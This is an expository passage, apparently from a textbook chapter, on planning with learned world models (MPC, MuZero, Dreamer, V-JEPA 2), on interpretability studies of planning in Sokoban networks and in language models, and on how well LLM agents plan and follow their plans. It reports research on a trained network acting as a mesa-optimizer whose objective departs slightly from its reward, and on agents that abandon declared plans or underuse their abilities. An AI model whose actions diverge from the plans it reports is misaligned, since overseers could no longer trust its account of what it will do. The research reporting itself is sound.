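So far, a designer has written the hospital robot's model, including the 4 battery units needed to drive from D to A. Nobody can write such a model for how a towel folds in a gripper. An agent can instead learn its model from records of what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. Training adjusts a neural network f until its prediction f(s, a) is close to the recorded next state.

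A learned network model has no preconditions or delete lists. Planners such as FF and LAMA derive their heuristics from these, so they can't use it. An agent can still run the model forwards by giving it a state and an action and getting a prediction of what happens next.

### Predict, score, act, repeat

The simplest way to plan with such a model is model-predictive control. Suppose a trolley is standing in the corridor. Ten times a second, the robot goes through four steps:

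1. It draws 500 random sequences of 20 steering commands.
2. It runs the model on each sequence to predict where the robot would go in the next two seconds.
3. It scores each prediction, for example by the distance left to the ward plus a large penalty for touching the trolley.
4. It carries out the first command of the best sequence, reads its sensors and starts again.

In symbols, the robot looks for the actions that minimise

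Σ c(ŝₖ, aₖ) + V(ŝ_H), where ŝₖ₊₁ = f(ŝₖ, aₖ)

Here c is the cost of each predicted step, H is the number of steps, and V estimates the cost of everything after the last step. Many agents improve on random sampling by keeping the best 50 sequences, drawing new ones close to them, and repeating this a few times.

The robot carries out only the first of the 20 commands it has just chosen and discards the other 19. It planned those 19 to check whether the first would lead to a good outcome. By the time it could carry them out, it will have a better reading of its position. Using that new reading helps because prediction errors build up. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the rest, a 10-step prediction is right 60% of the time and a 50-step prediction only 8%.

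Planning two seconds ahead is enough to steer around a trolley, but not to predict that the battery won't last for the drive home. The value function V has to account for these later outcomes, and because agents usually learn V as well, it also has errors.

### MuZero and Dreamer

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, runs Monte Carlo tree search on a learned model. In Go, chess and shogi it reached the level of DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero, which had the rules of each game to search with. MuZero had to learn what its moves would lead to. It consists of three learned functions:

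- **Representation** turns the current observation into an internal state, which is a list of numbers.
- **Dynamics** takes an internal state and an action, and gives the expected reward and the next internal state.
- **Prediction** takes an internal state, and gives its value and the moves that look promising.

The search happens entirely among internal states. The score of a line of play after three imagined actions is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³v, where the dynamics function predicts each reward r, the prediction function estimates the value v, and γ is the discount factor.

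Training compares the predicted rewards, values and moves with what happened in recorded games and with the results of the search. It doesn't require the internal states to describe the board, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the score, such as the background of a video game. This is efficient, but it ties the model to one goal. If a hospital trained a delivery robot this way to be fast and then asked it to be quiet, its internal states might contain nothing about noise. A PDDL model, by contrast, can serve any goal that its facts can express.

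Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses its model mainly during training. The model learns to predict internal states and rewards from recorded experience. Dreamer then starts from a recorded state, lets its policy choose actions for about 15 imagined steps, and adjusts the policy towards actions that led to more predicted reward. The policy can therefore practise for long periods without taking real actions. The third version learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples.

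Dreamer compares possible futures during training. When it acts, its policy network only outputs an action for the current state, so by the definition used here, the trained agent is not planning unless that network compares futures internally.

### Planning towards a picture

With a learned model, a goal can also be an image. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a network that first learned from more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot video from an existing collection to train a version that predicts the effects of a robot's movements.

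To place a cup, the robot gets a photograph of the cup in its target position. The network turns the photograph and the current camera view into internal states. The planner tries sequences of arm movements in the model and looks for one whose predicted state is closest to that of the photograph. After each movement, the robot takes a new camera image and plans again, as in model-predictive control.

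The researchers ran the system on Franka robot arms in two laboratories, where it picked up objects and placed them where shown. *World Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the system did this without rewards or task-specific training. It also explains that the network learns to predict only the relevant and predictable aspects of a scene instead of reconstructing every detail.

A photograph is easier to supply than a PDDL goal, but it is a vague instruction. If a lamp is on in the picture, the picture doesn't show whether that matters. Like a STRIPS goal, a photograph describes only the end state, so it can't specify that the robot must keep the cup upright on the way.

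### How search exploits errors in the model

When a model is inaccurate, more search can lead to a worse plan, because the plan with the highest estimated value is often the one whose value the model overestimates most.

Suppose every possible plan is worth exactly 10 points, and the model's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 2. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate:

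| Plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 10 |

The estimates are right on average, so the exaggeration comes entirely from choosing the highest one. This does no harm here because all the plans are equally good, but it would if the model were also wrong about bad plans.

Suppose the hospital has a service passage from A to B that the robot has hardly ever used. Driving through it takes 4 units, but the learned model predicts 2. The round trip D-A-B-D then appears to take 11 units by the passage and 12 by the corridor, so the planner chooses the passage. The robot arrives at B with 4 units left and can't make the 5-unit drive home.

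If the model had predicted 6 units for the passage, its error would have been just as large, but the planner would have chosen the corridor and the robot would have got home. Search tends to select plans that the model's errors make look better than they are. Errors that make a plan look worse tend to last, because a robot that never drives down the passage never gets the reading that would correct its model.

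Neural networks are especially prone to this because their predictions can be almost arbitrary in situations unlike their training data. A planner that tries thousands of odd combinations of commands is likely to come across some of these situations.

Replanning after every step limits how long an agent acts on a wrong prediction, but it helps only while the agent can still recover. The robot at B can no longer recover because it has too little charge left to get home.

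An agent can also train several models and avoid plans on which they disagree. Suppose three models predict 1, 2 and 3 units for the passage, and all three predict 3 for the corridor. If the planner uses the average plus twice the standard deviation, the passage counts as 3.6 units and the corridor as 3, so the robot takes the corridor. However, models that learned from the same records may share a mistake. The designer must also choose how heavily to penalise disagreement. If the penalty is too large, the robot will never discover a real short cut. Restricting the planner to actions close to those in the records has the same drawback.

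A more direct remedy is to carry out the chosen plan, record what happens and train the model again. MuZero and Dreamer both do this, so when the search chooses a plan that the model overrates, the real outcome soon becomes training data that can correct the model. In a game, such an error means losing a match, but a hospital may not accept a robot getting stranded each time the model is wrong. The search may also find another error once training has corrected the first.

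### A plan inside a Sokoban network

MuZero's designers built a model and a search procedure into it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether a network with neither built in can learn to plan. The network played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

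The network has three layers, which run three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each run a tick. The network's memory has a separate place for every square of the board. It learned from rewards alone, over 250 million moves. Earlier researchers had found that networks of this design did better than MuZero at Sokoban and solved more puzzles when given extra computing time. These results looked like planning, but they could also have come from good rules of thumb.

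Bush and colleagues looked inside the network with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that predict something from the numbers inside a network. One set of probes predicted, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it. Another set predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both sets could also predict "never". These probes did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network itself must have done much of the computation needed to predict its future moves.

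The researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network ran, some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In some puzzles the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the arrows matched the player's later moves more closely.

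This resembles bidirectional search, in which a planner works from both ends until the two searches meet. With three options at each step and a 10-step solution, a forward search may have to examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Two five-step searches have to examine 2 × 3⁵ = 486 in total.

A probe can show only that a network contains some information, and the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the information and see whether the network's behaviour changes as they predicted.

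Bush and colleagues altered the network's memory on 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route, and on another 200 in which a box could be pushed along either. They made the squares of the short route read as "never" and the start of the long route point along that route. An intervention counted as a success if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

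| Long route for | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

In the control, random changes also produced the long route in up to a third of cases. Changes along the probed directions produced it much more often, so the network's moves do depend on the plan that the probes read. The plan also became readable at about the same stage of training as the network began to benefit from extra time. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

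### Path channels and plan-extension kernels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. They found that 59 of the channels store planned movements, and named these path channels. A high number in a "down" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go down.

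The plan develops through small tables of weights, called kernels, which the network applies at every square:

1. **Start.** Some kernels mark the first steps next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. **Extend.** Plan-extension kernels lengthen each path by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. **Prune.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels pass these back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over.
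4. **Choose.** Where two paths leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between "down" and "right" left both routes active. Although the network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 allowed it to solve a 40 by 40 puzzle.

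The mechanism also explains why the network takes short routes. Training deducted 0.1 points for each move, but long routes don't get lower numbers in the path channels. The network usually chooses a short route because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The network therefore selects for something slightly different from what training rewarded, although the two agree on ordinary boards.

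Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Their evidence that it searches is strong, because they identified weights that carry out the search and found the same mechanisms in four other networks. But they explained only part of the network, and a network that plays one puzzle has little scope for a goal of its own.

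Taufeeque and colleagues also compared their channels with probes for changing the player's next move. For box movements, changing the channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases and using the probes in 82.5%. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. A probe learns to use any number that helps it predict, including numbers that are only correlated with the plan. The 20.7% is compatible with the much higher rates that Bush and colleagues found for the player, because the tests differed. Bush and colleagues steered whole routes in puzzles designed to have two solutions, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves in ordinary play. In many of those moves the player was pushing a box, and the player's own path channels have no influence during a push.

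### Rhymes that a language model chooses in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans the rhyme in a couplet before it starts the second line. Language models write one word or word fragment at a time, so the model could instead have written most of the line without a plan and then picked a word that rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers examined the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something recognisable, such as a word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

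Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, summarises the tests that followed. Suppressing these features and adding those for another word changed the ending only if the researchers made the change at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding the features for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The rest of the line changed too. When "rabbit" was suppressed, the language model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026, *What's the plan?*). However, the Anthropic researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some plans or the language model doesn't always make one.

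Other researchers can't repeat the whole experiment, because the language model and the tools are Anthropic's own. Several groups have instead tested open language models, and their results differ.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and found planning at every size. They took the average internal activity for first lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activity at a single point near the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme of the second line and often the words leading up to it. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

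In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for planning. A language model's internal representation of a future word must cause it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that the word fits (backward planning). They tested this on phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word "accountant" that follows. The largest model they analysed, Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters, usually got "an" right, but did worse when they removed its features for the coming noun. Smaller versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but strengthening their features for the noun made them choose "an" more often.

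Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning in couplets. In the larger Qwen-3 models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words did. In most couplets, the model seemed to begin the second line without much of a plan and look back for the rhyme near its end.

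Much of the disagreement with Maar and colleagues is about what steering changes. Steering often worked best at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. Making the network's representation of "wing" more like "light" may therefore change the sound to be rhymed with, rather than a plan for the second line. Even a language model that looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word of the second line would then write a different one. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning, because the line break has no sound to rhyme with.

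In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested where language models plan a rhyme, using three model families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes a word later. Ma and Rui then replaced the internal activity at the line break with activity from a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of lines (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though the rhyme could be predicted from their activity at the line break. Those models continued to use the last word of the first line to choose the rhyme.

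In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves to the line break at around layer 30, about halfway through the network. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Size alone doesn't explain the effect, since a language model with more than twice as many parameters didn't show it.

Jacopin tested four small language models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and found no plan at the line break. In 703 of 720 samples, adding a word's features there made the model begin the next line with that word, and the rhyme stayed the same. Because he had selected features by the words they tend to produce, he could have missed features that represent a plan, so he also replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with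 4 without the replacement. Jacopin takes these results as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies, not as a refutation of it.

Hanna and Ameisen explain why being able to predict a model's future words isn't enough to establish that it plans. A probe could easily predict the later output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the program needs no plan. A successful intervention shows that the network uses the information, but doesn't show that it compared alternatives. If an intervention fails, the plan may still be somewhere else or spread over many places. The Sokoban network does compare alternatives, because its competing routes suppress each other until one is left. In the rhyme experiments, the best sign of a comparison is that "rabbit" and "habit" were active together.

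### The map and plan of a language-model agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to act over many steps. GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, was given a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time, reasoning in writing before each move.

The agent's moves were less accurate on larger grids and grids with more walls. Mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the agent's moves depended on the task rather than on accidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues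 suspect that the language model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the agent's internal activity. A small neural network identified about 70% of squares correctly. It found the approximate positions of the agent and the goal but was poor at identifying walls. On 11 by 11 grids, it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. This gap should be interpreted with some caution, because a more powerful probe can compute more of the reconstruction itself instead of reading it from the agent's activity.

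The decoded map might explain some of the agent's mistakes. A move into a dead end makes sense if the agent's map has no wall there. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. But an inaccurate map would make some wrong moves look right by chance, since there are only four directions and often more than one good move. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the decoded map slightly less well than the real grid (82.5% against about 87%). Arghal and colleagues say this is because they picked a single square each for the agent and the goal when the decoded positions were blurred.

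Other probes made predictions for the agent's next ten moves all at once. The best probe predicted the next move correctly in 41.5% of cases using internal activity from before the agent wrote its reasoning, and in 66.5% using activity from afterwards. Predictions of the next five moves together were more accurate with the earlier activity, from which the probe got all five right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell after the reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Written reasoning seems to shift the internal activity away from the layout and later moves and towards the next move.

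Arghal and colleagues tried to change the agent's moves by copying in activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activity one layer at a time, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the agent gave its move. The first is nearly the same as showing the agent a different grid, and the second is close to replacing its decision, so the experiment leaves open whether the agent uses the map that the probes decoded.

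## How well language-model agents plan and follow their plans

The program that runs a language model as an agent determines whether the model writes a plan before acting and whether anything makes the agent follow that plan. Two agents with the same language model can therefore behave quite differently.

### Agent designs

ReAct has the language model reason in writing before each action, without a separate plan. The hospital robot can therefore respond to a closed corridor at once, but it isn't required to add up the battery units for the whole trip before it sets off.

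Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared ReAct with several ways of adding a plan. The easiest, Plan+ReAct, has the language model write a plan and then puts that plan in the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent. The agent can read the plan at every step, but it can also ignore it. In four other designs, the program itself controls how the agent uses the plan:

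| Design | How it works | The robot at A finds the corridor to B closed |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined | Writes a complete plan and carries it out in order, without revising it | Still tries to drive to B |
| Sequential | Carries out one step, looks at the result and may rewrite the rest | Can plan the drive home instead |
| Hierarchical | Divides the task into subgoals and gives each to a separate worker | The worker for ward B fails, but the medicine has arrived |
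| Search | Carries out several plans separately, and a language model picks the best run | Another run may have started with the linen |

The search design needs a way to start over. This is easy in a simulator, but a real robot can't recover the battery charge it used on the first attempt.

Other designs search before the agent acts. In Tree of Thoughts, the language model proposes several ways to continue a partial plan, scores them, and continues only from the best. This is a little like greedy best-first search with the model's scores as the heuristic. Unlike that search, however, the program permanently discards partial plans with low scores, so one bad score can remove the only route to the goal.

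A language model can also write the problem in PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner, or write its own plan and have a validator check it. Either way, the model has to interpret the task, but it doesn't have to track every precondition.

### Language models against classical planners

Language models failed most early tests of planning. Their plans for PlanBench, a widely used set of problems, often looked plausible but failed validation, particularly when objects and actions had meaningless names. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models can't plan by themselves but can help other planning systems.

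Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that newer language models do not fit this description. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, which reduced the risk that the models had seen the solutions in training. The tasks were also much larger than those in PlanBench, whose block-stacking problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 actions. The new block-stacking tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 actions.

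Each language model received the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. The validator VAL checked every plan, and valid plans of any length counted. Three classical planners (LAMA and two winners of the 2023 competition) had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. In a second test, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. This doesn't affect classical planners, which use names only as labels.

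| Planner or language model | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

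Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. It did better in four domains and worse in the other four. In Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with and without allergies, it solved 44 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, a planetary exploration domain, it solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Without Childsnack, the classical planner would have solved more tasks overall, 211 to 201. The language models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats many times, perhaps because an agent that has found the pattern needs little further search. In block stacking, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the simple method mentioned earlier, which starts by putting every block on the table.

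With random names, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar domain anyway, for instance identifying Sokoban from a grid with things to push. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never the other four. I calculate a net loss of seven tasks in each group, so the recognised domains don't account for its small drop. It used far more text to reason about the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or word fragments).

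The two sides of the comparison had very different resources. A classical planner runs on one processor core and typically solves a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. A planner with comparable resources might have solved more tasks, although extra time often helps little when the number of states grows exponentially. Classical planners also have a clear advantage when the plan must be as short as possible, because a language model can't guarantee that its plan is the shortest.

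### Letting the language model write the problem

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that uses a language model to write the problem and a classical planner to solve it. The language model turns a request in ordinary English into a structured list of objects, goals and constraints, then into PDDL. The planner looks for a plan, and a validator reports errors. The language model uses these reports to choose a repair, such as correcting the syntax or adding a missing constraint. After at most four rounds, it translates the plan back into English.

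They compared this system with the same language models working alone. The success rates on PlanBench, in per cent, were:

| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Block stacking, disguised | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, disguised | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

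GPT-5.4 improved greatly with the planner, while Gemini 3 Flash already did so well without it that it had almost no room to improve. This difference is surprising, since the problems are small and both models are recent. It may come partly from settings such as how long each model reasons before it answers. GPT-5 mini graded the answers. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate varied by 6.8 percentage points on average, which is too little to explain GPT-5.4's gains on PlanBench.

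The planner helped less with scheduling. On trip planning, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 5.3% of cases alone and 3.3% with the planner. Part of the reason may be that the model and the benchmark interpret the request differently. The benchmark counts a travel day as a day in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 counts it only in the city of departure. A planner given the wrong rule will produce a plan that satisfies that rule but not the request. Translating a problem for a planner can also lower the success rate. On hard Sokoban puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% by itself and 20% with the PDDL system.

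If an expert has already written the domain description, the language model may have to supply only the goal. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, who work for a planning company, tested six language models from 2025 on this task. Their colleagues wrote 90 goals in plain English, half of which could not be expressed in their domain. The models gave correct answers for 92% to 96% of the goals.

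The six language models' most common error was to write a PDDL goal when they should have answered that none was possible. They did this 18 times and wrongly refused a possible goal 9 times. The first error is also harder to notice. If a nurse asks the hospital robot to deliver linen quietly, and the domain contains nothing about noise, the language model may write only "linen at B". The planner then finds a plan, the validator accepts it, and nobody learns that the request for quiet was dropped.

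An agent can also use a validator as a tool. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025) built a block-stacking simulator in which an agent can submit a whole plan for checking before it moves anything. The agent's instructions tell it to read the rules, look at the current state, write a plan, have it checked, correct it and only then act. The program doesn't enforce this order, so the agent could skip the check.

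### Planning in advance and planning while acting

A test from October 2026, part of the study in which Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues checked language models' plans against hidden PDDL models, seems to contradict the good results against classical planners. In the offline setting, the language model wrote a complete plan in advance. In the online setting, an agent could use tools to inspect the current state or carry out an action, but one illegal action ended the run. The best offline combination, GPT-4o with written reasoning, solved 31 of 40 solvable tasks, or 77.5%. The best online combination, GPT-4o with ReAct, solved 16, or 40%.

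The choice of language models probably explains most of the contrast with Corrêa and colleagues' results. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models not trained for long reasoning, because researchers had designed the prompting methods for such models. GPT-4.1, which also lacked this training, solved only 20 of 360 tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' test. The task format also differed, with one group supplying exact PDDL and the other supplying prose. Neither study tested the same model on both formats, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

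The rule about illegal actions makes long tasks very difficult, because the chance of at least one error grows with every action. This is also true of a plan written in advance, since one illegal action makes the whole plan invalid. The rule's more important effect is that it prevents the online agent from learning from a rejected action and trying something else. The simulator built by Jobs and colleagues allows the agent to do this.

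Even with this rule, acting online should have been no harder than planning offline. An agent could retrieve the full task description with four tool calls, write the same plan as it would offline and carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues proved that an agent which does this scores at least as well as the offline planner if it has enough tool calls, and every successful offline plan fitted within the limit. But the agents committed to one action at a time, before they had a complete plan. They inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to look when unsure.

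More elaborate designs didn't solve this problem. One added a critic, a second call to the same language model that had to approve each action. The critic received the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state, so illegal actions were almost as common as before. Rejected proposals also used up tool calls, and 15% of runs on solvable tasks ended because they had no tool calls left. Offline, Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as much text as a direct answer and did worse for three of the four language models. With only 40 solvable tasks, none of the differences between methods was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

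The agents were particularly bad at recognising impossible tasks. In 360 runs on unsolvable tasks across both settings, they declared the task unsolvable only 32 times (8.9%). More than half of the correct offline answers came from one task in which neither of a robot's grippers could pick up a ball. The agents almost never made the opposite error, wrongly declaring a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 runs. In BDI terms, they rarely drop an intention when its goal is unreachable.

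Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their results don't show whether newer language models are better at recognizing tasks that have no solution. A classical planner can prove that a small task has no solution, but if a language model wrote the PDDL description of the task, the proof applies only to that description. For example, if the model left out a corridor, a possible delivery could appear impossible.

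### Declared plans and executed plans

Even a good plan doesn't help if the agent abandons it for no reason. Oota and colleagues gave three language models tasks in a simulated household (ALFWorld), on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and in software repair (SWE-bench Verified). A program compared the plans that Plan+ReAct agents had written with what they then did. A run counted as keeping the plan's structure if the agent carried out all the steps the program could identify, in the declared order. Extra actions in between were allowed. The percentages of runs that kept the structure were:

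| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

In ALFWorld, the agents followed longer plans less often. They kept to between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, between 5% and 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more. Some decline is inevitable because missing one step is enough to fail. If Gemma were equally likely to miss each step whatever the plan's length, its rate would fall from 50% for the shorter plans to about 36% for those with six or seven steps. It actually fell to 5%, so Gemma seems more likely to miss any given step in a longer plan, or perhaps the tasks that need long plans are harder in other ways.

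The exact percentages are uncertain because it is often unclear whether an action carries out a step. Two people who checked 100 runs had an agreement score of only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with each of them about equally well. The measure also counts sensible departures as failures. For example, if a nurse has already taken the medicine to ward A, a robot is right to skip that delivery, but the measure counts this as breaking its declared structure.

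Success rates help to show when keeping to a plan is useful. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash in ALFWorld, they were:

| Design | Plan steps completed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a plan | – | 44% |
| Plan+ReAct | – | 48% |
| Predefined | 87% | 56% |
| Sequential | 100% | 63% |
| Hierarchical | 81% | 84% |
| Search | 99.6% | 92% |

Writing a plan and leaving the agent to follow it raised success by only 4 percentage points. The designs in which the program controls execution did better, but completing more of the plan didn't always mean solving more tasks. The sequential design completed every step but failed at more than a third of the tasks. Its agent could rewrite the remaining steps, so it could finish a plan that no longer led to the goal. The hierarchical design succeeded far more often, even though it left almost a fifth of its steps undone.

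Part of the search design's advantage comes from having several attempts, so Oota and colleagues also ran ReAct three times and had the same judge choose the best run. Search still did better, by 12 to 38 percentage points depending on the language model. In software repair, the hierarchical design raised DeepSeek's success rate from 36% with Plan+ReAct to 44%. On Mind2Web, however, its best design solved 5.7% of tasks, about the same as ReAct without a plan (5.8%).

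These gains also depend on someone already knowing which design suits the tasks. When DeepSeek chose a design for each ALFWorld task itself, it solved 72% of them, much better than 48% but well below the 92% it reached by using search every time. The language models generally preferred some designs over others, but there was no reliable sign that they matched designs to individual tasks. Examples of good choices helped in most cases.

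Another language model graded the quality of the plans, and its grades had almost no relation to success (the correlation was never above 0.18). DeepSeek's search plans received the lowest average grade of any design but solved the most tasks. An operator who approves a plan because it reads well is therefore relying on weak evidence, and the agent may not follow the plan anyway.

### Having a capability and using it

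When GPT-4o solves 77.5% of tasks offline and 40% online, its lower score can't simply be a lack of planning ability. It could have done better by using an ability it had already demonstrated. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure this kind of shortfall. They define goal-directedness as a language model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. In simplified form, the measure is

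GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its capabilities − random score)

A value of 1 means that the language model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than choosing at random. A weak model that makes full use of its abilities can therefore score much higher than a strong one that does not.

In the simplest task, the agent is given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement contains a random error. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose the agent would reach 17 cm if it measured as well as it can, but it actually reaches 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

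Everitt and colleagues tested how well a language model measures block heights by giving it only that task and recording its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks with the greatest measured heights. In other tasks, the language model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers while random events interfered with its actions.

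Most of the eight language models fell short of full goal-directedness, meaning that they did not use their full capabilities to reach the goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but it did no better than the others when it also had to choose the arrangement.

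The language models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly general property of each model. The ranking also roughly matched the results of a separate test in which a tower collapsed and the agent could rebuild it or give up. Encouragement had a limited effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

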